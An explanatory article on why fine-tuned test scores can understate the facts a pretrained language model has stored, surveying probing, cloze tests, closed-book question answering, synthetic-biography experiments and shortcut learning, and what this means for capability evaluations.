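# How much pretrained language models know beyond what fine-tuning reveals, and what that means for capability evaluations

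## What does it mean to say that a language model knows something?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and extends it by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. In learning to do this from a vast body of writing, it also stores many facts. Developers often judge what a model can do by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a task, and then scoring its answers. That score can understate what the model has stored, and researchers don't yet know by how much. The gap matters most to people who test new models for dangerous abilities before release, because a test that misses stored knowledge makes a model look safer than it is.

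### Training a model and questioning it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. The result is called a base model. Nobody enters facts into it one by one, but a model makes fewer errors predicting articles about a rock band if it stores where the band first played. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) treats pretraining as the main phase in which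 models acquire knowledge.

A base model may well respond to a question with another question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on inputs paired with the outputs they want, which makes those outputs more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. For a weight table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns (about 16.8 million numbers), the addition might be the product of two thin tables that together hold about 65,000 numbers.

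Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers instead of on example answers. A person or a program scores each answer the model produces, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as running code the model has written.

A prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. Changing the prompt changes the output but not the weights, so a tester can add instructions, worked examples or background material and see whether the answer improves. Many current models also write intermediate reasoning before they answer, and testers can often switch this on or off.

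At each step, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule uses these probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Repeated sampling generates many answers to the same question, drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the answers can differ. Researchers who use repeated sampling often report pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

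Greedy decoding and sampling can lead to different conclusions about what a model knows. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone asks a model where the band Oasis first played, and the correct answer is the Boardwalk. The model gives "Boardwalk" a probability of 0.4 as the first word of its answer and "The" a probability of 0.6. After "The", it gives "Haçienda" 0.4, "Boardwalk" 0.3 and other venues the remaining 0.3. Greedy decoding then produces "The Haçienda", which has a probability of only 0.24 as a whole answer, while 58% of samples would name the Boardwalk. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of mismatch as one reason not to judge what a model knows by a single generated answer.

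A language model turns a prompt into probabilities through many layers of computation. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a prediction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to study what the middle layers of a neural network do. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the general approach back to 2015, when researchers looked for grammatical and semantic properties in the lists of numbers that represented single words. High accuracy means that the information is in the hidden state. Low accuracy can mean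 either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to find it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

### One fact, four tests

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that asks about each fact in several ways, and four of those ways are enough to show how much the result depends on how the question is asked. The paper's example is the fact that Oasis played their first gig in August 1991 at the Boardwalk club in Manchester.

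The easiest test for the model is completion. The tester cuts off an article about the band just before the name of the club and lets the model continue. This closely resembles pretraining, and the text before the cut also helps by supplying the names and dates that surrounded the fact when the model learned it. But a model tuned for conversation may continue the sentence in some other sensible way that never mentions the club, so Calderon and colleagues add a version that keeps the article and ends with a question.

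A direct question, such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?", gives the model only the band's name and the relation, without the article. The question still follows the order of the source, which mentions the band before the club.

The reverse question gives the venue and asks for the band: "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Such questions need careful wording because more than one answer may be correct. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a reverse question about one of them must also name the director. Even when the wording is good, models often fail at reverse questions. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained models on statements about invented celebrities, so that nothing learned in pretraining could help or interfere. According to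 *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. In one set the name always came first, as in the statement that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Models trained on statements in one order failed to generalise to the other, so learning who Daphne Barrington was did not enable them to name the film's director.

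In the multiple-choice test, the model sees the reverse question with a list of possible answers, such as Oasis, Blur, Pulp and Suede, and picks one. A blind guess is right one time in four. Calderon and colleagues compared the two formats in 13 models. When the models had to produce the answer themselves, all but one did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but reverse questions were no harder when the models could choose from a list. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and have trouble only in producing the answer. The models may not hold it in both directions, though, since a list containing "Oasis" would let a model work forwards from the band to the club. Either way, the fact is somewhere in the weights, and a tester who asked only the open reverse question would have missed it.

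Take, then, a model that completes the article correctly, answers the direct question, fails the reverse question and picks Oasis from the list. Describing it takes three terms:

- A fact is **encoded** if the weights store it, as some test shows, whether or not the model can produce it when asked.
- A model **recalls** a fact when it produces an encoded fact in answer to a question.
- A fact is **expressed** in a given test if the model gets it right in that test, with that prompt, that decoding rule and that way of scoring.

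The model in the example has encoded the fact about the Boardwalk. It recalls the fact when the question names the band but not when the question names the club. In the multiple-choice test it expresses the fact, though this is closer to recognition than to recall.

A right answer is good evidence that a model has encoded a fact, but not proof. The model might have stored only that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and inferred the answer from those two facts. Calderon and colleagues therefore switch off written reasoning when they test for encoding. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that a fact is not encoded, because it shows only that the model did not express the fact under one set of conditions. Even many failed tests cannot quite establish that a fact is missing from the weights, since an untried prompt might still bring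 it out.

### Rival definitions of knowing

None of this settles which results deserve the word "know", and researchers use it in different ways. In one common usage, the loosest, a model has mastered a piece of knowledge if it correctly answers the corresponding question. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, uses this definition. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, find that much research does too. Researchers turn a database entry into a sentence with a gap, and credit the model with the fact if it fills the gap correctly in at least one wording.

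A model that answers correctly with one wording may fail with another. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but names Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". It seems odd to say that such a model knows the capital of Germany. One solution is to require the right answer for every paraphrase. A stricter definition also requires related facts, so a model that knows Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should also know that he lives in Miami. The strictest definition that Fierro and colleagues formalise requires the model to believe everything that follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. Very few people would meet this standard, and no experiment could test it fully.

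Calderon and colleagues use both a loose standard, which they call *encoding* a fact, and a strict one, which they call *knowing* it. They ask a model each question eight times and count it as passed if more than half of the gradable answers are right. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two tests that include the source article. It knows the fact only if it passes all four ordinary questions, which are a direct question and a reverse question, each phrased two ways. By these definitions, the model in the Oasis example encodes the fact but does not know it.

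Gekhman and colleagues define knowing a fact as ranking right answers above plausible wrong ones, which a model can do to a greater or lesser degree. Unlike other definitions, theirs accounts for facts with several correct answers. A model that knows where the Empire State Building is should rank both "NYC" and "New York City" above the name of any other city. Because the definition doesn't require the model to produce the answer, a model can count as knowing something it would hardly ever say.

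Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge that researchers can use. Fierro and colleagues set out five definitions from the philosophical literature, then surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups preferred different ones. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosophical paper, observes that there is no clear account of what kind of knowledge models might acquire, or of the conditions for attributing it to them. It proposes a form of tacit knowledge.

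How much knowledge fine-tuning fails to reveal depends on how knowledge is defined. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gets 90 facts out of 100 right in at least one context, 75 when asked a single direct question about each, and 60 when it has to succeed in every phrasing and in both directions. After fine-tuning, it answers 70 of the direct questions correctly. That score is 20 facts below what the model knows by the loosest definition, 5 below by the middle one, and 10 above by the strictest. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. Looser definitions are better for estimating what someone could get out of a model with effort, and stricter ones for estimating what an ordinary user can rely on.

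### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model may do badly under those of the test and well under others. Evaluators therefore try elicitation, which is any procedure (prompting, tools, fine-tuning) meant to bring out the best performance a model is already capable of. A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show without elicitation.

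Knowledge matters here because most tasks draw on facts that the prompt doesn't supply. A company might want to know whether a model can write walking tours of Manchester's musical history. The job takes planning and decent prose, but the stop at the site of the Boardwalk also requires the name of the band that started there, which is the reverse question again. The company fine-tunes the model on a few hundred sample tour stops, asks about the Boardwalk and gets the wrong band. This shows that the model doesn't express the fact in that test. It may still give the right answer to a customer who pastes in a paragraph about the group's early days or asks where Oasis first played.

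With walking tours, the worst outcome is that the company gives up on a product that would have worked. The consequences of an error are far more serious when developers are evaluating whether a model could help someone do serious harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. To rule this out, an evaluator needs evidence about what the model has encoded and what other people could get it to recall. A low score after one round of fine-tuning is only indirect evidence of either.

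## Why would a test that uses fine-tuning understate what a model knows?

Fine-tuning is one way of getting answers out of a model, and nothing guarantees that it is the best way. That is most of the argument for treating a fine-tuned score as an underestimate. In full, the argument has five steps:

1. A fine-tuned score records what one procedure got out of a model, with one dataset, one format for questions and answers, and one budget of examples and computing time.
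2. If the fine-tuned model correctly answers questions it did not see in fine-tuning, that is evidence that pretraining had already stored the answers.
3. If it fails, the answers may be missing from the weights, or they may be there but out of this procedure's reach.
4. The score is therefore at best a lower bound (a figure that the true one cannot fall below) on what the best of all procedures would get out of the model.
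5. Only experiments can settle whether the true figure is far above the bound or close to it.

The argument also fits in one line. Let R(p) be the number of facts in a test that a model gets right under procedure p, and let E be the number of those facts that its weights encode. Then

R(fine-tuning) ≤ max R(p) ≤ E

The maximum covers every procedure that doesn't itself supply the answers. Without that restriction, a tester could train the model on the answer key and get full marks. The left half is true by definition as long as fine-tuning meets the restriction. The right half also requires correct answers to come from encoded facts, not lucky guesses.

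Suppose a test covers 1,000 facts, of which the model has encoded 800 and recalls 600 after fine-tuning. Of the 400 wrong answers, 200 concern facts the model never stored and 200 concern facts it stored but failed to recall. The tester can't tell these apart from the score, so the number of encoded facts could be anything from 600 to 1,000. The tester then prompts the base model with a few worked examples. It gets only 550 right, but 100 of these are facts the fine-tuned model missed. The two methods together have recovered 700 facts, so the lower bound rises from 600 to 700, even though prompting scored lower than fine-tuning.

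The argument establishes the direction of any error but not its size. If the fine-tuned model had recalled all 800 encoded facts, the argument would still hold and the score would be exactly right. Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023) measured part of the shortfall in *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*. They first collected facts that a model could supply when prompted, then fine-tuned the model on a task that needed only those facts. Every model they tested still made a substantial number of errors, which ignorance of the facts could not explain.

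### Measuring knowledge with prompts

The argument goes back at least to 2019, when it concerned prompts. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) gave the models of the time a cloze test, a set of sentences with a word missing, such as "Dante was born in ____". One of the models was BERT, which learned in pretraining to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it. The paper counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. On 34,039 facts from Wikidata, an online database, the larger version of BERT did this 32.3% of the time, but always giving the most common answer for each type of fact (French for everyone's native language, for example) would have scored 22%. BERT had the right word among its top ten about 60% of the time, though for some questions, such as those about birthplaces, a list of ten famous cities would often include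 the answer.

Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence pattern by hand for each type of fact, and noticed that other wordings sometimes worked better. They argued that the test therefore measured a lower bound on what the models knew. They compared this to an ordinary database, where a user who searches for "is-working-for" may get no result even though the database contains the fact under "works-for".

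Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise the bound by finding better prompts. They collected new wordings from Wikipedia sentences and made others by translating prompts into German and back. Some small changes had large effects. Replacing "is affiliated with the ... religion" with "who converted to" raised accuracy on questions about religion by 60 percentage points. Replacing "plays in" a position with "plays at" raised accuracy on questions about sport by 23 points. A weighted combination of prompts raised the accuracy of the smaller version of BERT from 31.1% to 39.6%. The model's own weights didn't change, so it seems to have already known the extra facts.

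Jiang and colleagues also counted the facts that BERT got right with at least one of their prompts. The total was 52.6%, more than 20 points above the score with hand-written sentences, and it is the closest the early work came to a maximum over procedures. It somewhat overstates BERT's ability, because the model had about forty chances to get each fact right by luck, and a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which attempt to believe.

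### Measuring knowledge by fine-tuning

The cloze test allowed only one-word answers, and its results depended heavily on wording. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, instead tested T5, a Google model that can write answers of any length. They fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs, then gave it new questions and no documents to consult. This method, called closed-book question answering, tests parametric knowledge, which is what a model can supply from its own weights. They wrote that by giving T5 only the question, "we can determine how much knowledge it has stored in its parameters".

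If fine-tuning reveals only a lower bound on what a model knows, Roberts and colleagues claimed too much, and several of their own results show why. The largest T5, with 11 billion weights, scored 32.6% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Accuracy usually levelled off after a few hundred of the 20,000 training steps, and training for longer on the same data didn't help. But a plateau shows only that one procedure has reached its limit. Roberts and colleagues then added extra pretraining before fine-tuning, in which T5 practised filling in names and dates in Wikipedia sentences. Its score on a set of quiz questions rose from 50.1% to 60.5%, but the score alone can't show whether the practice added new facts or made old ones easier to retrieve.

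Marking errors and flawed questions also made T5 seem to know less than it did. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that automatic marking had rejected and found that 40 were correct. Half of those were phrased differently from the answer key, and the other half were valid answers that the key had left out. Another 17 questions couldn't be answered without knowing when they were asked or which article they referred to. Adjusting for these problems raised T5's score on Natural Questions from about 36% to 57.8%.

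Genuine errors are also ambiguous. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART, a model of similar design, had trouble both remembering details and answering questions about details it had remembered. A wrong answer in an ordinary test could come from either problem.

Correct answers need checking too, because the model may have seen them in fine-tuning. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) found that about 30% of the test questions in three popular datasets had a near-duplicate in the training set. On Natural Questions, a fine-tuned T5 correctly answered 77.2% of the duplicates, 22.2% of the questions where only the answer had appeared in the training set, and 9.4% of those where neither the question nor the answer had. BART did so badly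 on new material that its overall score, 26.5%, was slightly below that of a program that found the most similar training question and copied its answer.

A tester who wants evidence of stored knowledge should count a question as "unseen" only if neither the question nor its answer is in the fine-tuning data. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are the most likely to appear there, so removing them makes the test harder by leaving the more obscure ones. This may partly explain the 9.4%.

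### Why fine-tuning came to look like the stronger test

None of this shows that fine-tuning is better than prompting at bringing out what a model has learned. The case for fine-tuning rests on tasks where prompting reveals nothing. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) took checkpoints of the small open model OLMo-1B, which are copies saved partway through its training. They tested each one twice, first by prompting it with four worked examples and then after fine-tuning it.

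One of their tasks was MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Prompted checkpoints did no better at the end of pretraining than near the beginning. The final checkpoint scored 32.7%, about what blind guessing among three labels would give. Sun and Dredze took the most probable of the three labels as the model's answer, so the low score wasn't merely a result of badly phrased answers. After fine-tuning, the same checkpoint scored 79.2%.

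Late checkpoints also gained much more from fine-tuning than early ones. On the tasks OLMo could not do when prompted, fine-tuning added an average of 6 points at step 1,000 of pretraining, 15 at step 18,000 and 29 at step 342,000. After that the gain stayed roughly level. The fine-tuning data and recipe were the same each time, so the difference must have come from pretraining. Sun and Dredze conclude that pretraining had been improving the model in a way that showed only after fine-tuning, so prompting alone would have missed the improvement.

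This is a good reason not to rely on prompts alone, but it is weaker evidence that the ability was already in the weights, because the later checkpoints may have learned the task faster from the fine-tuning examples. The tasks mostly tested skills such as inference and summarising rather than recall of facts, and the only model with results throughout pretraining was small.

By the end of pretraining, fine-tuning added almost nothing on tasks that OLMo could already do when prompted. Models that Sun and Dredze fine-tuned to classify text also got worse at writing it, losing an average of 61% of their score on tasks that required writing. Someone who tested only those fine-tuned models would have badly underestimated how well the original models could write.

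Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a similar advantage for fine-tuning in OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Their tasks included school maths problems and multiple-choice exam questions. Prompted models did no better than chance on these until pretraining had brought their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, below a certain threshold. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, which means that weaker models could do the task. Snell and colleagues describe the pattern with a simple formula:

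accuracy = A × max(T − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, T is the threshold, B is the score before any improvement and A sets how fast accuracy rises once the loss drops below T. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, through T = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. As D grows, T rises, so weaker models can get below it. The same checkpoint can therefore look incapable after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples and capable after fine-tuning on several thousand. A tester who reports a single fine-tuned score has tested only one value of D, often set by how much data was available.

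Fine-tuning is rightly considered the stronger test on tasks like these. But the same results show that a reasonable-looking procedure can miss a lot of what a model knows, so fine-tuning may well miss some of it too.

### Two objections

Someone might object that knowledge isn't a capability if no procedure can extract it. A fact that can never be extracted from the weights can't help a user or harm anyone, so evaluations don't need to measure it.

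This is consistent with the lower-bound argument. Someone testing capabilities needs to know the middle term of the inequality, which is the most that any procedure could get out of the model. They don't need to know E, which matters more to people who study how models store facts. In the invented example, if the best possible method would recall 700 of the 800 encoded facts, the fine-tuned score of 600 is too low by 100, not 200.

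Testers can't observe this maximum, only the results of the procedures they have tried. In 2019, someone using only the hand-written sentences might have concluded that much of what BERT knew about religion could not be extracted, but rewording the sentences was enough to extract it. Gekhman and colleagues report a more extreme case. For 9% of their questions, a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples, yet a probe of its hidden states ranked that answer above every wrong answer in the set. Someone with the model's weights, a trained probe and a list of candidate answers could have identified these facts. Using the probe to choose among the model's own sampled answers also gave a 12% relative improvement in accuracy over greedy decoding.

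Whether a fact can be extracted therefore depends on who is trying, what access they have to the model and how much they will spend. A developer has some excuse for ignoring methods that need the weights if it lets people use the model only through a website, but no excuse if it publishes the weights.

A more damaging objection is that fine-tuning can teach a model what it was meant to reveal. A correct answer would then be no evidence that pretraining had stored it, and the score would not be a lower bound on what pretraining stored. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that this can happen even when a tester trains only the prompt. They replaced the words of the prompt with lists of numbers and adjusted these numbers using facts that were not in the cloze test. The smaller BERT's accuracy rose to 48.6%, but the same method got correct answers from a network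 with random weights, which had no pretraining.

This is because facts of the same type follow patterns. An organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and the Chevrolet Impala comes from Chevrolet. Zhong and colleagues could predict 10,546 of the 34,039 test facts using simple word statistics and copies of BERT with some or all of their weights randomised. On the remaining facts, their trained prompts still did better than the hand-written ones (33.0% against 24.3%), so some of the improvement was probably real recall.

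Full fine-tuning can learn far more of such patterns than a trained prompt can. If 100 of the 600 correct answers in the invented example came from patterns in the fine-tuning data, the score would be evidence of only 500 encoded facts. If enough answers came from these patterns, a fine-tuned score could overstate what the model knew before fine-tuning.

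## Why can fine-tuning fail to reach facts that a model has stored?

Fine-tuning can miss a stored fact for at least three reasons. Pretraining may have tied the fact to a cue that the question doesn't contain. The fine-tuning examples may have rewarded a shortcut for getting answers right. Or fine-tuning may have made the model worse at recalling what it knew. Testers need to tell these causes apart, because better fine-tuning can often fix a bad shortcut or damaged recall but may do little when the fact is tied to a missing cue. Much of the evidence comes from older models such as BERT, which are tiny by today's standards, though a 2025 study examined damaged recall in newer models of up to 32 billion parameters.

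### Facts tied to the wrong cue

When a model trained on real text answers a question correctly, it is hard to know whether it learned the answer from an article or from a similar question in that text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed this doubt by inventing 100,000 people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program chose these at random, except that the employer determined the city of work. It then turned them into six-sentence biographies, choosing from about 50 templates for each sentence. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

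Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a small model (124 million weights) from scratch on all the biographies, until it could predict the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as what Anya's major was, and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had been trained on the second half's biographies but not on questions about them, so any right answer that wasn't a guess had to come from the biographies.

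When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the fine-tuned model could answer almost every question about the first half of the people but only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. More than half of that 9.7% came from birth dates, which always followed the name and which the model got right 33% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a model with 682 million weights, 1,350 passes over the biographies, and many settings of both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but none of these solved the problem.

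Changing the pretraining text did. The table gives the average accuracy on people whose questions the model had not seen.

| Text the model learned from | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|
| One biography each, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography each, random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings each, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording each, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings each, in random orders | 96.6% |
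| One biography each, fixed order, with questions about half the people mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |

The last row had no separate fine-tuning stage. The same mixing gave 77.7% on more natural biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li had generated with Meta's Llama model. But questions made up 80% of the training tokens, which is very unlike ordinary pretraining. The model also first learned the answers for people whose questions it had seen, and only later connected those answers with the biographies in a way that let it answer questions about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to students preparing for an exam by working through past papers.

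Sentence order matters because the model predicts each token from the text before it. In a fixed-order biography, Anya's name, birth date, birth city, university and major all come before her employer. Her name identifies her, but her birth date and city together almost always do too, since there are 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities for 100,000 people. A model could therefore predict her employer correctly by associating "born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton" with "works for Meta", without linking Anya directly to Meta. A question that gives only her name doesn't include the date and city that this association depends on.

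Shuffling the order of each person's facts helps because the employer sometimes comes right after the name, and the model then has to predict it from the name alone. One random order per person is not enough, because five in six people still have another attribute before their employer, and the model never sees their facts in any other order.

### Finding where the model keeps a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with two kinds of probe. In one, P-probing (P for position), they ran whole biographies through the pretrained model and took its last hidden state at six places, each just before one of the attributes. They trained linear classifiers to predict all six attributes from each place, 36 tasks in all. They froze the pretrained weights but added a very small trainable adjustment to the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

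If a classifier can identify the employer before any of the biography's attributes have appeared, the model has linked the employer to the person's name. If it succeeds only after the other attributes have appeared, the link is to those attributes.

For the model that had learned from one fixed-order biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time, barely better than guessing, until the place immediately before the employer's name. There, accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. For the model that had learned from five reworded and reordered biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% for all six attributes from the first place.

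In a further experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies in which the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the city of work. The three pairs could come in any order. The classifiers predicted the second member of a pair much better once the first had appeared. The model had linked birth cities partly to birth dates, even though the two were unrelated.

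P-probing results depend on how the biography is worded, so Allen-Zhu and Li also used Q-probing (Q for query), in which the input is only a person's full name between a start marker and an end marker. They trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from the last layer's hidden state at the end marker. The classifier's accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned model's across the different sets of biographies. When the classifier could not predict an attribute from the name alone, the fine-tuned model generally could not answer questions about it either.

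Accuracy did not improve significantly when Allen-Zhu and Li also allowed small changes to the main body of the model during P-probing, so these failures probably did not happen just because the probes were too simple.

### How well-documented people help the rest

Rewriting every obscure web page five times is impractical, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether varied text about some people would help the model answer questions about others. They added a second group of 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five reworded and reordered biographies each. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities.

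Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although each still had just one biography, with its sentences in random order. On the Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The probes showed that the model now tied the original people's attributes more directly to their names. Training on the celebrities had apparently taught it a way of storing facts that it then used for everyone.

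The extra text had to resemble the original biographies. Books and Wikipedia articles did not produce the same improvement, and the celebrities' biographies helped less when they differed in format from everyone else's.

All this makes it hard to say how often the problem affects real models. Pretraining text describes famous people and events in many wordings, and Allen-Zhu and Li think this explains why large models succeed at answering questions. Fine-tuning may still reach a fact that appears on only one page if there is plenty of varied text about similar things. The facts most at risk are probably those that appear rarely and in an unusual format, such as an entry in an old parts catalogue. Allen-Zhu and Li report that other researchers confirmed their results on Llama-7B, which had already been pretrained on ordinary text, but that model is also small and old.

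In a later paper in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much stored knowledge fine-tuning could extract from models of different sizes. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights on up to 10 million invented people, rewording and reordering the facts each time a person appeared. They counted a fact as memorised if the model could supply it given the original text before it, and as extractable if the model could give it in answer to a question after fine-tuning on questions about other people.

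The two counts were nearly the same in most models. They differed only in models filled to capacity, at about 2 bits of information per weight, where the extractable count was lower by a factor of 1.2. Such a model might complete 90% of the biographies' facts but answer only 75% of the questions. These figures are favourable because the text was as varied as possible and Allen-Zhu and Li reported the best of nine LoRA settings. When each person had only one, unvarying biography, models could store almost as much, but fine-tuning could extract almost none of it.

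Better fine-tuning did not fix the problem in any of these experiments, but the fine-tuning examples always gave the answer immediately after the question. A model that has memorised a biography can presumably recite it when given the name, and the recitation would include the employer. Fine-tuning a model to recite the memorised text before answering might therefore recover some of these facts. Training it on rewritten biographies would also work, but this would teach the model the facts again, so the result would not show what the model had stored before.

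### Shortcuts in the fine-tuning data

A model can also leave easily reached knowledge unused, because fine-tuning rewards right answers however the model arrives at them. In the best-known example, which concerns grammar, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT scored 84% on the standard test, but they suspected that it relied partly on the shortcut of assuming that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first.

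The training data contained little evidence against the shortcut. Among about 393,000 training examples, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". BERT could have handled these by learning a separate shortcut for negation.

McCoy and colleagues then wrote a test called HANS, made up of 30,000 sentence pairs, in which this shortcut or a narrower version of it gives the wrong answer for half of them. If an actor paid a doctor, for example, it does not follow that the doctor paid the actor. BERT was almost always right when the shortcut worked and did far worse than chance when it didn't. Its accuracy was 0% on pairs where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The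 lawyer saw the doctor".

BERT could probably distinguish subjects from objects, because the same pretrained model had done well in earlier tests of subject-verb agreement, which require the distinction. McCoy and colleagues also doubted that fine-tuning had erased this knowledge, since MNLI is much smaller than BERT's pretraining text. They thought the fine-tuning examples had not shown BERT that the distinction mattered for this task.

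But BERT may not have known grammar well enough. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested this possibility. If BERT already knew the grammar and only had to learn to use it, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others. Otherwise, it would need many examples of each construction.

Min and colleagues made new training examples by swapping the subject and object in sentences from MNLI. Adding 1,215 of these to the training set raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on the HANS examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer, without hurting its performance on MNLI. On simple swaps of subject and object, accuracy was 53% with 101 added examples and 100% with 405.

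BERT also improved on constructions that were not in the added examples. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses, and from 41% to 89% on sentences with phrases such as "behind the manager". A few hundred swapped sentences could hardly have taught BERT how relative clauses work, so it had probably learned this in pretraining.

Passive sentences were an exception. Accuracy on these reached only 13% when Min and colleagues added the swapped sentences and 1% when they added passive sentences instead. They suggest that BERT may never have learned enough about the passive to apply it after a little training. This is plausible, but different examples might have worked.

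Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) note in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that probes can read a lot of grammatical information from pretrained models, yet fine-tuned models often behave as if they lacked it. This can happen if a model's choice of rule depends on both how easily it can extract a feature of the text and how strongly the fine-tuning examples favour that feature. Whether two sentences share the same words is easy to extract, while who did what to whom is harder and needs more examples in its favour. Lovering and colleagues suggest that if both features were equally easy to extract, a model might need little or no explicit evidence to prefer the better rule. They showed that ease of extraction correlates with the choice of rule, but not that it causes the choice.

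Something similar could happen with facts. Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on questions about where companies have their headquarters, and most of the answers are capital cities. The model could do well by learning to name the capital of the company's country. It might then answer "Rome" for Fiat, even if it had stored the fact that Fiat is from Turin. Shortcuts like this probably don't explain every failure, though, because Kazemnejad and colleagues designed their task to rule them out and their models still left some knowledge unused.

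Better fine-tuning fixes shortcut learning if testers know which shortcut to look for. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples similar to those in HANS, BERT did very well on new examples of the same kinds. In other tests they left some kinds out. The added data in one of these included many passive examples where the second sentence did not follow from the first, but none where it did. BERT then got 0% on passive examples where the second sentence did follow, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, which was to reject all passives.

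### Damage from unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning data often contain facts a model did not learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how these new facts affect the model's recall of facts it did learn. They used one model, Google's PaLM 2-S, and questions based on Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company.

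They began by finding out what the model already knew. They put each question to the base model with 10 different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they collected one answer by greedy decoding and 16 by sampling, which makes 170 answers per question. They sorted the facts into four groups:

- **Highly known** (24% of facts): every greedy answer was right.
- **Maybe known** (23%): some greedy answers were right.
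- **Weakly known** (17%): no greedy answer was right, but at least one sampled answer was.
- **Unknown** (36%): all 170 answers were wrong.

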